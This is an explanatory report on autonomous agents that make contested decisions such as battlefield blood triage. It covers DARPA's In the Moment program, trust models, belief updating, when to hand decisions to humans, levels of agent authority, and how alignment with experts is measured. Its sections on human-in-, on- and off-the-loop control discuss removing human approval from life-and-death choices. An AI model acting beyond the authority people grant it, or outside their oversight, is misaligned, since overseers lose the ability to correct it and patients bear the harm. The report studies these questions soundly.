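# Trust in autonomous agents that decide where no answer is clearly right, and how to test them against humans

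## What a decision without a right answer is, and what it means to trust an agent with it

An autonomous agent is a software system that chooses and acts without a person approving each choice. Developers usually build and test such systems on tasks where someone can tell whether a choice was correct. A smaller line of research, much of it military and medical, studies how to build agents for decisions where experts disagree and nobody can identify the correct answer, even afterwards. It also studies when people should trust these agents and how to compare them with human decision-makers.

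The usual example is battlefield triage, the sorting of wounded people when there is too little care for all of them. Suppose a medic at a forward position has two wounded soldiers and two bags of whole blood. One soldier is bleeding internally from a gunshot wound in the abdomen. Only a surgeon can stop the bleeding, and without blood he will die before he reaches one. The other has lost a lot of blood from a fragment wound in the leg. A tourniquet has stopped the bleeding, and he will very probably live if he gets the blood and may well live if he doesn't. A helicopter is on its way, but nobody knows when it will land. One bag would not be enough for either man. Given the same facts, one experienced medic gives both bags to the soldier with the abdominal wound, and another gives both to the soldier with the leg wound.

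The shortage, at least, is realistic. *Revised french military transfusion doctrine for large-scale combat operations* (Pons, Frattini and colleagues, 2026) plans for up to eight units of whole blood per transfused patient. The doctrine lets a nurse near the front start a transfusion when a casualty meets two of five criteria, including a heart rate above 110 and a penetrating wound, so both soldiers could easily qualify. When casualties outnumber units, priority goes to patients who have survivable bleeding that someone can control within a realistic time, and who stand to benefit from blood in the meantime. This guidance is sensible, but how much it helps this medic depends on how well she can guess when the helicopter will land.

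### Odds, unknown odds and values

The working definition of a difficult decision comes from *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for proposals by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. A decision is difficult when trusted decision-makers often disagree about it, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values all complicate it. A chess problem that takes a lot of thought is not difficult in this sense if it has a solution that every strong player will accept once they see it.

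Several kinds of trouble hide in that definition, and it helps to pull them apart. Start with risk, where the odds are known. Suppose the soldier with the abdominal wound survives with probability 0.6 if he gets the blood and the helicopter arrives in time, and otherwise dies. The soldier with the leg wound survives with probability 0.9 with the blood and 0.6 without it. (All these numbers are made up.) Write *p* for the chance that the helicopter arrives in time. The expected number of survivors is then:

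- blood to the abdominal wound: 0.6*p* + 0.6
- blood to the leg wound: 0.9

The two options tie at *p* = 0.5. If the medic knows that *p* is 0.7, treating the abdominal wound saves 1.02 lives on average, compared with 0.90 for the other option, so someone who cares only about that average has a right answer.

Ambiguity means that nobody knows the odds. Economists illustrate it with two urns, one holding fifty red and fifty black balls, the other a hundred balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. The medic's decision is like a bet on the second, because she has no figure for *p*. A cautious colleague assumes that the helicopter will be late and treats the leg wound. A more hopeful one remembers that it has mostly come on time. Neither has the data to show that the other is wrong.

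Values can still conflict when the odds are known exactly. In the earlier example with *p* = 0.7, if the two men's chances are independent, giving the blood to the soldier with the abdominal wound produces more survivors on average but leaves a 23 percent chance that both men die. Giving it to the soldier with the leg wound cuts that chance to 10 percent at most. No further medical information will settle whether to maximise the average number of survivors or to make as sure as possible of saving somebody.

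Official guidance does not settle who should receive scarce medical care. *Allocating scarce medical resources during armed conflict* notes that the World Medical Association permits no distinction between patients except clinical need, while a joint statement involving the Red Cross calls for "equitable use of resources" without explaining what that means. In a starker example from *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering language models towards chosen values, a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unadjusted model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. Given the same facts but prompted to give great weight to moral desert, the model chose to treat the other person first.

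Most doctors would probably not consider the thief's case a dilemma. Seelig, Orzechowski and Steger (2026), in *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*, interviewed 14 military and 12 civilian physicians in Germany, and all of them rejected social criteria in triage. The physicians largely agreed that the aim is to save as many people as possible, and they described military triage as following an algorithm. Seelig and colleagues don't claim that the results of this small study generalise, but they are a useful reminder that much of triage follows accepted procedure, which leaves a smaller set of difficult decisions. The two medics face one of these decisions, since both use only medical criteria and want to save lives, yet they choose differently.

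The decision is harder when the facts and priorities change quickly, while the medic is still deciding. Ten minutes after she hangs the first bag, the helicopter can turn back or a third casualty can arrive. Pons and colleagues say medics may reconsider a transfusion already under way if bleeding stays uncontrolled and surgery is out of reach. Orders can also change, and a unit that learns it must hold out for two more days has a new reason to keep blood in reserve. Developers of self-driving cars can write fixed risk values into the training simulation because traffic rules hardly change from day to day. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Matt Turek, then the manager of the agency's program, argued that combat and commanders' intentions shift too much for that approach.

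### Why an accuracy score fails

Testers normally collect cases with known answers, run the system on them and report the share it gets right. This works for recognising objects in photographs, because people agree on what the photographs show. The medic's case has no known answer. A tester can construct one by polling experts, which is the usual method in medicine. In every study retrieved for the systematic review *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, researchers used the judgement of a selected group of clinicians as the standard.

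In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, three senior emergency physicians independently graded the urgency of 657 hospital cases. They disagreed on 155 (23.6 percent), which they then discussed and settled by majority vote. An agent that matched the final label in the other 502 cases and gave an outvoted physician's answer in each disputed one would score 76.4 percent. A reader would consider that mediocre, even though a board-certified specialist had given each of the agent's answers.

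This problem should not be exaggerated for ordinary hospital work. Some of the 155 disagreements were probably slips that discussion corrected, and the physicians' initial agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the problem grows with the share of contested cases. When physicians ranked patients for intensive care in *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, their overall agreement was only 0.51, rising to 0.61 with a structured algorithm. In a test made up entirely of difficult decisions, an accuracy score would mostly measure how often the agent sided with the majority. The majority's answer also contains a value judgement. *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* points out that people cannot agree on appropriate triage until they agree on how much risk to accept and how many resources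 to spend.

So "as good as a human" needs another meaning. DARPA borrowed one from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ or a diseased area. Researchers compare the line an algorithm draws with the whole spread of lines experts draw. If the algorithm's line falls inside that spread over many trials, they call its performance comparable to a human's. In triage, the spread consists of trusted experts' decision-making tendencies, such as how much risk they accept, and an alignment score measures how well an agent fits into it.

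This improves on accuracy, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that experts may split into two groups. If half of all medics give both bags of blood to the soldier with the abdominal wound and half give both to the soldier with the leg wound, an agent that gives each soldier one bag matches the average but no actual medic. DARPA anticipated this and asked bidders to explain how their scores would handle distributions with more than one peak. The second weakness is harder to fix. Experts can share a mistake, and an agent whose decisions fall within their range will share it too.

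### In, on and off the loop

Engineers describe the human role by where the person sits relative to the "loop" of observing, choosing and acting. With a human in the loop, the agent recommends which casualty should get blood, and the medic must approve before any is sent. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human off the loop, no person approves or supervises the individual decision. People still exercise control, but they do so beforehand, when they choose the agent, set it up and decide where it may act.

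Many teams working on triage keep a human in the loop on principle. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) commits to this and presents its system as support for expert responders. The drone in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* gives frontline medics information, and the project team treats the medics' say over the decision as an ethical requirement.

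DARPA, by contrast, excluded any approach that needs a human in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions, whether in the program's tests or in use. Its two motivating examples suggest why. In one, soldiers with little medical training have to carry out triage where the injury happened, so their approval would be a weak check on the agent. In the other, the commander of a combat hospital delegates triage to an agent that developers have tuned to decide as that commander would. DARPA expects that the commander would probably still be responsible for the agent's decisions, as well as everyone else's.

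### What trust is and what it rests on

A person who can check every choice an agent makes has little need to trust it. The off-the-loop case therefore relies heavily on a definition of trust from organisational research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does. The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other.

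The definition excludes some things that look like trust. Predictability alone is not enough, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee trusts him with bad news. Likewise, always giving blood to the nearest casualty would make an agent predictable without making it trustworthy. People also cooperate without trust when a powerful manager will punish cheating, or when they have no alternative. And a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather without trusting it, because trust requires another party.

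In the model Mayer and colleagues built around the definition, trust comes from three perceptions of the other party. Suppose the hospital commander is deciding whether to let a new surgeon run triage for the night.

- **Ability** is skill in the particular domain. A brilliant surgeon may be poor at sorting thirty casualties in ten minutes.
- **Benevolence** is the belief that the surgeon wishes the commander well, apart from any selfish motive.
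- **Integrity** is the belief that the surgeon holds to principles that the commander finds acceptable. Consistency alone won't do, since a person can be consistently selfish.

Trust also depends on the commander's own propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that matters most at the start, when the commander knows little about the surgeon. Early on, integrity counts for more than benevolence, because the commander can learn of the surgeon's integrity by reputation but needs time to see the surgeon's goodwill.

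Before acting, the commander weighs trust against perceived risk, meaning the likely gains and losses in the situation, apart from anything to do with this particular surgeon. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the commander hands over the night's triage. Otherwise, the commander stays. The same level of trust can therefore lead to different decisions on a quiet night and during an attack. A good night then raises the commander's view of the surgeon's ability, benevolence or integrity, and a bad one lowers it. Mayer and colleagues proposed all this for others to test, and warned that it might not apply to relationships outside organisations.

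The definition applies to a party that people perceive as acting with a will of its own. Software is far from that, and it is not obvious what benevolence would be in a program. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See replaced ability with performance, or what the automation does and how reliably; integrity with process, or how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation; and benevolence with purpose, or why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) adopt the same substitutes in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, but note that the older model does not map one-to-one onto machines. For an agent off the loop, purpose looks like the weakest substitute, since an operator learns about it mostly from what the designers choose to disclose.

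### Calibrated trust, reliance and delegation

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See describe failures in both directions, called overtrust and distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, though the controllers could have helped.

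Trust that matches capability on average can still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See added two further qualities. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is low when someone trusts an excellent agent barely more than a poor one. Specificity is whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A medic with specific trust might rely on an agent for leg wounds but not for abdominal ones, and stop relying on it when a sensor fails.

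Anyone can locate the diagonal for a navigation system by checking the ship's position, but this is only partly possible for a difficult decision. A tester can check whether the agent read a pulse correctly, but there is no comparable check on whether it was right to prefer the more certain rescue, so part of the horizontal axis has no agreed scale.

This report distinguishes between trustworthiness, trust, reliance and delegation. Trustworthiness is the degree of trust an agent merits. Trust is a person's attitude towards the agent, and it can be mistaken. Reliance is acting on what the agent does or recommends, and delegation goes further by handing over the decision itself. A medic who follows the agent's advice relies on it but keeps the decision, whereas a medic who leaves the agent to allocate the blood has delegated the decision.

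Trust and delegation don't always occur together. Lee and See note that operators sometimes trust automation but don't use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit. An exhausted medic with six casualties may delegate to an agent she distrusts because she has no one else. Researchers who infer trust from delegation have to rule out such explanations. This is pressing because Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as the willingness to delegate, which is very close to delegation itself.

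### The In the Moment program

DARPA's In the Moment program tests whether people will delegate difficult decisions to an agent that decides as they would. According to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the hypothesis is that "alignable algorithms will increase a particular human's willingness to trust" AI with such decisions. The 2022 call divided the work into four areas: characterising trusted decision-makers, building agents that match them, evaluating the results, and addressing policy, law and ethics. To keep the evaluation independent, DARPA barred the evaluating contractor from the first two areas. It had chosen its teams by June 2023, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). The plan was to spend 24 months on triage in small units, matching agents to a group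 of experts, and then 18 months on mass-casualty triage, matching them to one individual. Kitware, a contractor that builds the agents, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cyber defence. Kitware also reports a higher target, that people should prefer delegating to the aligned agent over an unadjusted one 85 percent of the time, up from 60.

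The hypothesis fits the 1995 model less well than DARPA's use of that model suggests. DARPA treats the alignment score as a stand-in for perceived risk, but Mayer and colleagues excluded anything about the particular trustee from perceived risk, and alignment is a fact about the trustee. Alignment is closer to integrity, which here means that the agent follows principles the commander accepts. On that reading, alignment could raise the commander's trust without changing the danger of the situation. It would not change the agent's ability either, because DARPA defines the attributes it wants to match as things that shape an expert's decisions apart from competence and expertise. An agent could therefore share the commander's attitude to risk and still misjudge which soldier is bleeding to death.

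## How the agent is organised to decide, wait or hand over as conditions change

Whether an agent notices that a soldier is bleeding to death depends more on how it takes in information and how often it looks again than on whose values it follows. In most designs, the agent runs a loop in which it observes, updates its beliefs about the situation, generates options, evaluates them and acts, then watches for signs that the plan no longer fits.

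### The decision loop

Suppose an agent controls the two bags of blood from the earlier example. It has monitors on both soldiers and a radio link, but nothing it observes can settle whether the helicopter will arrive in time. Engineers model such a problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the true state of the world, which changes from step to step, and receives only imperfect clues to it. So it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state, and revises that belief after each step:

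*b′(s′)* ∝ *O(o | s′)* × Σₛ *T(s′ | s, a)* *b(s)*

Here *b(s)* is the old probability of state *s*. *T* is the chance that the world moves from *s* to *s′* after action *a*, and *O* is the chance of seeing observation *o* if *s′* is the true state. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) also uses *T* and *O* to describe how an environment responds to an agent built on a language model.

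In an example with made-up numbers, the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that the helicopter is on course to arrive in time. Every five minutes, one in ten helicopters that were on course falls behind and none catches up, so after five minutes the probability drops to 0.63. The radio then reports fog, which has a probability of 0.3 if the helicopter is on course and 0.6 if it is late. Multiplying gives 0.63 × 0.3 = 0.189 for on course and 0.37 × 0.6 = 0.222 for late, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a probability of 0.46 that the helicopter will arrive in time. If the aim is to save the most lives on average, the soldier with the abdominal wound should get the blood only when that probability is above 0.5, so the fog report reverses the decision.

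The formula also shows how information goes stale. With no news, the belief falls from 0.7 to 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and then 0.46, so the preferred patient changes after twenty minutes. An agent without the *T* term would still be using 0.7. The formula cannot supply the starting figure, which the cautious medic and the hopeful one disagreed about.

Agents built on language models seldom do this arithmetic. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes them as acting on the history of their observations, usually a growing transcript. That transcript can contain a pulse reading from an hour ago and another from a minute ago, and nothing forces the model to give less weight to the older one.

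For the middle of the loop, *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write out its options before choosing. The model lists the possible actions and the relevant factors, then fills in a table of how each action fares on each factor. It weights the factors (which is where a particular commander's preferences could enter), drops those with negligible weight, applies any constraints and picks the action with the highest total. On 200 triage problems, GPT-4o matched the stated preference with 79 percent accuracy using this method, against 55 percent when it answered directly. However, those problems did not change over time. An agent in a changing situation has to repeat the filtering, because a factor it drops as trivial at the start, such as the stock of blood at the next post, may determine the best action twenty minutes later.

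Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, define an action's age as the time between the observation it is based on and the moment it takes effect. This includes the model's response time and any delay before the action can start. Whether the action works depends on the state of the world when it takes effect.

The last step, watching, needs a rule for when to replan. For the agent with the blood, good triggers include a belief that crosses 0.5, a third casualty, a tourniquet that slips, and hearing nothing from the helicopter for too long. A pulse that rises from 94 to 96 should not trigger replanning. In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a trigger of this kind that uses little compute, for agents that monitor web pages. A small program compares the page with an earlier copy once a second and calls the language model only when something has changed.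 The model then checks whether the change is the one the agent is waiting for.

### Act now, gather information or hand over

On each pass through the loop, the agent can act, look for more information or hand the decision to a person. Suppose a decision made now has a 0.6 probability of being right, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. Acting now is then worth 0.6. Ten more minutes of checks would raise the probability to 0.8, but the patients would deteriorate in the meantime, reducing the value of a right decision to 0.7. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the agent should act now. Waiting would be better only if a right decision kept more than 0.75 of its value.

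The agent could also hand over to a surgeon at the field hospital, who would be right with probability 0.9 but takes longer to reply. If the value of a right decision falls steadily by 0.03 a minute, which matches the loss of 0.3 in ten minutes, handing over with a delay of *t* minutes is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.03*t*). This exceeds 0.6 as long as *t* is below about 11 minutes. The delay includes sending the message, waiting until the surgeon is free, and getting the answer back.

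The surgeon may also never answer. If she replies in eight minutes, handing over is worth 0.68. If the radio fails, the agent must decide alone after eight minutes, when its own choice is worth only 0.46. Handing over therefore beats acting at once only if the chance of a reply is above 63 percent. Sometimes the agent can avoid the choice by hanging the first bag of blood and asking about the second while it runs. This allows a few more minutes for a reply, but nobody can take back the blood already given.

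For the contested part of the decision, "right" can only mean agreeing with a chosen standard. If that standard is the commander's judgement, he is right by definition, and the only drawback of asking him is the delay. The break-even delay then rises to about 13 minutes.

The agent's estimate of its own confidence, 0.6 in this case, also has to be fairly accurate. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, point out that this accuracy matters only near the threshold where the choice changes. When the surgeon is eight minutes away and sure to reply, that threshold is 0.68. An agent that reports 0.75 when the true figure is 0.6 will keep a decision it should hand over, but confusing 0.2 with 0.4 does no harm because the choice is the same either way.

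The threshold depends on valuing the outcomes correctly, which is easy to get wrong. In an example from the same paper, a player can keep $20 or pay it to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. Canal and colleagues advise opening the box when confidence is above 25 percent, but they deduct the $20 from the win and not from the loss. Counting it consistently gives a threshold of 20 percent.

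### How authority is set

The calculation applies only to actions that somebody has authorised the agent to take. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of authority. An agent may prepare, which here could mean drafting an allocation of the blood without showing it to anyone. It may suggest the allocation for a medic to review. Or it may execute, starting the transfusion without further confirmation, and only this level takes the human out of the loop. The level can differ by task, so a commander might let the agent execute decisions about tourniquets but only suggest decisions about blood.

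For cars, the engineering body SAE International uses six levels of automation, from none to full. An important difference is that at level 3 the driver must take over when the car asks, while at level 4 the car must reach a safe condition by itself. An agent that depends on a human to take over is therefore not really "off the loop" (operating without human involvement), however rarely it asks.

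Developers can limit which actions the agent may take within a level. An agent might allocate the blood at its own post but be unable to order blood from another post or stop a transfusion that a medic has started. Such limits are more dependable when separate software enforces them than when they appear only in the model's instructions, which the model can misread.

Finally, the agent needs a fallback for when no decision arrives in time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in games that apply a default action when the agent is late. In Snake, the default is to keep moving in the same direction, which is safe until there is a wall ahead. A self-driving car can often stop at the roadside, but triage has no equivalent. If the agent withholds the blood, the soldier with the abdominal wound dies. The fallback is therefore itself a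 triage decision, and a person has to make it in advance.

In a study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after a single case in which an agent used a different level of authority from the one the person preferred, even though the outcome was correct. Returning to the preferred level did not necessarily restore trust.

### One decider or several

When there are several aid posts, someone has to choose how many agents make decisions and whether some have authority over others. One central agent could allocate all the blood, a hierarchy could have a senior agent set goals for local agents to carry out, or each post could have its own independent agent.

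| Organisation | Speed | Consistency | Spread of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Slow if reports queue or radio links fail | One rule for every casualty | One mistake reaches every post |
| Hierarchy | Fast for local choices, slow for changes of goal | Shared goals, some local variation | Bad goals travel down and bad reports travel up |
| Independent | Fast everywhere | Similar casualties may get different care | Local, unless the agents share a weakness |

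The exception in the last cell matters because independent agents will often be copies of one model. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that going from one copy to five on the same tasks raised accuracy from 7.1 to 12.1 percent and used nearly five times as much text. Perfect selection among the five answers would have reached only 13.3 percent. If the copies had failed independently, at least one should have succeeded on about 31 percent of the tasks. Much of the gap probably comes from tasks that were too hard for every copy, but a second agent gives no protection on those tasks.

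Gaia2 (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. In one version, the main agent cannot use the apps and has to send instructions to a subordinate agent for each app. This hierarchy helped a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick, but gave a stronger one, Claude 4 Sonnet, no better results for its cost. Teams using only the weaker model completed 8.5 percent of tasks and teams using only the stronger one completed 29.3 percent, while mixed teams completed between 16 and 19 percent whichever model was in charge. Froger and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy helps only when the main agent sets clear goals and messages pass reliably in both directions, and that errors can otherwise cascade.

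Messages also take time. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Nine out of ten human pairs can defuse an entry-level bomb before the timer runs out. No pair of agents from the five model families tested managed it. The models still struggled when given a single puzzle and unlimited time to think, so slowness explains only part of the failure.

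### Tests in which the world keeps moving

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model works out its answer, but in Gaia2 time keeps passing. One task is to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and to order one if nobody has replied after three minutes. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1 percent, but scored 0.0 percent on these timed tasks. When Froger and colleagues removed the delay caused by the model's thinking, its timed score rose to 34.4 percent. With the delay left in, timed scores fell as reasoning increased, from 5.2 percent at the minimal setting to 2.3 at the low one and 0.0 at the highest. On ordinary tasks with many steps, scores at the same settings rose from 31.9 to 52.7 and then 69.2 percent. These models date from 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date, but later tests found the same conflict between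 thinking and timeliness.

Wen and colleagues varied speed and difficulty separately in three simple games. A planning agent, which reasons at length before it moves, saw its score fall from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 as the games sped up. A reactive agent, which answers within every step, coped with speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The best design ran both at once, with a slow model planning in the background and a fast one reading its unfinished notes before each move. It still scored 0.58 at the highest speed and 0.50 at the highest difficulty. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports a similar advantage for background thinking in scenarios from the video game Doom.

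The planning agent scored poorly even when the world changed slowly. When Wen and colleagues ran the three games in real time, with the world advancing only once every six minutes, it scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00. A medic would recognise six minutes as a realistic interval between changes.

Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model built to choose quickly among set options, which took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the game paused for each answer. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone was not enough, since no model averaged more than 16.62. Jev's average rose to 24.19 after two rounds in which the slower model studied Jev's failures between games and wrote short rules for it to follow. Armies do something similar when they write triage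 doctrine in peacetime so that medics don't have to work it out under fire.

The test closest to the medic's problem is in *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models planning tasks in simulated versions of real cities. A task might be to arrange a dinner for several people, and in the changing version the chosen restaurant might close while the agent is still planning. Average success was 19.1 percent when the city stayed fixed, 5.7 percent when relevant facts changed, and 4.0 percent when irrelevant events happened as well.

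Zhou and colleagues then gave three of the models every update they needed. These models averaged 21.9 percent in the fixed city, 16.3 percent when given the updates, and 7.2 percent when they had to find the updates themselves. So roughly three-fifths of the loss came from failing to find out what had changed, and the rest from failing to use that information.

All these tasks have checkable answers. They test whether the loop works but don't measure how an agent weighs one life against another. They are still relevant, because an agent that fails to notice a closed restaurant could just as easily fail to notice a diverted helicopter.

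### What each failure looks like in a log

A useful log records when the agent observed something, when the world changed and when the agent's action took effect. The log can then show whether the agent acted on stale information, because something relevant will have changed between its last observation and its action. In one of Pan and colleagues' games of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the board. But the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake turned one square too late and died.

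In LiveGeo, agents made between 72 and 95 percent of their queries in the first third of the task. After a change that mattered, only about one run in five included a query aimed at what had changed. Making more queries did not help much, because agents mostly asked about other things.

A tester who reads only the agent's own account can miss a subtler version of this failure. In more than a third of the LiveGeo runs where the agent saw every necessary update, it reported the changes correctly but still made a wrong decision. The log contains an accurate sentence about the closed restaurant, followed by a plan that doesn't work.

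Endless information gathering shows up as a long series of queries during which the preferred option stays the same. Zhou and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 had to identify a café from a street photograph. It misread the number 39 as 29 but still found the right café and noted that it had. It then kept searching for number 29 until the run ended without an answer.

Constant checking is a related fault. Maldaner and colleagues found that on short monitoring tasks their agents slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. They then gave GPT-5.4 tasks of up to 40 minutes and a tool for sleeping between checks. It completed 56 of 100, at a median cost of $4.65 each, and most of its failures came from giving up too early. With the trigger that wakes the model only when the page changes, it completed 69 at $0.48 each. Constant checking made the successful runs about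 16 seconds faster, which is worth less than 0.01 at the rate of decay in the triage example.

None of these benchmarks measures how often agents hand over unnecessarily, but the earlier arithmetic suggests checking the log for a growing queue and for replies that arrive after the break-even point. Suppose six casualties arrive together and the agent refers all six to the surgeon, who takes four minutes over each. Her answers arrive after 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 minutes. Only the first two arrive before the 11-minute break-even point, so the other four patients would have done better, on average, if the agent had decided at once.

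It might also show a long run of replies that match the agent's first choice. This may mean that the agent had no need to ask, or that a tired surgeon is approving whatever appears on the screen. A tester can tell the two apart by sending her some of the cases without the agent's recommendation.

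## Measuring how trusted people decide and how closely an agent matches them

Suppose a hospital commander wants an agent that decides as his best medics would. He cannot describe how they decide, because they disagree with one another and few of them could state exactly how they weigh one life against another. DARPA's 2022 call for proposals set out a procedure for measuring how such experts decide. A team picks a few trusted experts, called the reference pool, and a list of attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how someone decides. The team then writes probes, which are questions that reveal an attribute by forcing a trade-off. The experts answer on their own, and the team turns their answers into a profile. The agent answers the same probes, and an alignment score measures how closely its profile matches theirs.

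### The pool and the attributes

DARPA expected a pool of about three to five people whom the military already trusts with critical decisions, and it did not expect them to agree. If they conferred before answering, they might settle on a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone, and the team would lose the variation it wants to measure.

Teams have identified attributes mainly by asking experts. A group of contractors led by Raytheon BBN planned to interview medical professionals and first responders about how they make trade-offs at critical moments, then design experiments based on their answers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values*. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) based its attributes on earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

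Another contractor, SoarTech, began with three attributes chosen with a retired Army surgeon: willingness to deny or withdraw care, concern for patients' later quality of life, and priority for the mission (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*). Participants also took standard psychological tests of traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules. If people who score as cautious on these tests also choose the cautious options in the probes, the probes are probably measuring a real trait.

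By the time of its main studies, SoarTech had narrowed the list to two attributes, value of life and quality of life. The program's evaluation team later used four others, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues define in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*.

| Attribute | A high scorer tends to | A low scorer tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Value of life | Treat casualties who are likely to survive, so that more people live | Treat the most critically injured, even if fewer people live |
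| Quality of life | Favour patients who should recover good function | Treat patients who may be left with severe impairments |
| Merit | Favour patients who were not to blame for the situation | Disregard blame |
| Affiliation | Favour members of their own unit | Disregard units |
| Personal safety | Protect themselves when treatment is dangerous | Accept the danger |
| Search or stay | Look for more casualties | Stay with the ones they have |

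The name "value of life" is a little misleading, since low scorers also care about lives but put the worst injured first. The World Medical Association permits no distinction between patients except clinical need, so merit and affiliation may seem strange things to build into a medical agent. Measuring a tendency doesn't mean endorsing it, but an agent that faithfully copies a person will copy it too. Cohn and colleagues warn, for example, that a strong quality-of-life preference could lead an agent to neglect patients with severe disabilities. They want medical doctrine to limit how far an agent can follow one person's preferences.

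DARPA said in 2025 that there is no canonical set of attributes. One of its examples, how much information an expert needs before deciding, is not in the table. *ALIGN* uses a different set of six: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Some of these overlap with the table (moral desert is close to merit), but two teams could still give the same medic quite different profiles. An agent could also match her on merit and affiliation but differ on risk, and a score based only on the first two would not show the difference.

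### A probe for saving the most lives

SoarTech wrote ten probes for value of life. Each presents two casualties and five courses of action, and the participant must pick one. An invented probe in that format might read:

> You are alone with two wounded soldiers. Help will arrive in one hour. If they live, both men can expect a full recovery.
>
> **Soldier A** has a gunshot wound in the abdomen. His chance of survival is 25 percent if you stay with him for the hour and 5 percent if you leave him.
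>
> **Soldier B** has a fragment wound in the leg. His chance of survival is 90 percent if you stay with him for the hour and 50 percent if you leave him.
>
> You have one minute to choose.
>
> 1. Stay with A for the whole hour.
> 2. Spend most of the hour with A and the rest with B.
> 3. Divide the hour equally.
> 4. Spend most of the hour with B and the rest with A.
> 5. Stay with B for the whole hour.

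Staying with A saves 0.75 lives on average and staying with B saves 0.95, so the fifth answer indicates the strongest preference for saving the most lives. An expert might give the five answers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The probe gives the survival chances because without them a choice could reflect a person's forecast as well as their values. In the earlier example with the two bags of blood, a medic who chose the soldier with the abdominal wound might have wanted to help the worst injured man, or she might have wanted to save the most lives and expected the helicopter to arrive on time. The line about recovery is there for a similar reason. If B were also more likely to walk again, a person who cared about quality of life would choose him too.

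Cohn and colleagues ran into this difficulty in a rehearsal with 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. Many participants found the scenarios, some of them in virtual reality, too unclear to apply their usual strategy with confidence. The team shifted its aim from immersion to making the trade-off obvious. It added a standard injury-severity score, TRISS, that summarised each patient's visible vital signs. Participants could then see how badly hurt each patient was, but still had to decide how much that mattered.

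A probe that supplies the odds measures a medic's values more cleanly because it removes some of the uncertainty that made the decision difficult. The drawback is that a medic in the field has to guess the odds, and how she handles the guessing is part of how she decides.

DARPA wanted most probes to offer fixed options like these, because open-ended answers are harder to quantify. It also asked for "psychological fidelity", meaning that a probe should put people through the same mental processes and stress as the real decision. Time limits and restricted information are two ways to do this. The agent gets the same questions and may use only the medical documents the evaluators supply.

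### Why one number was not enough

SoarTech at first used a single number per attribute, such as 0.7 for value of life, to describe the person an agent should match. In a small internal test, it compared this with a fuller description, using three other attributes: maximisation (holding out for the best option), orthodoxy and sacred values. With the single number, alignment scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, even when the team had deliberately written an agent's decisions to match the target. The scores were therefore not much use for identifying an agent that matched.

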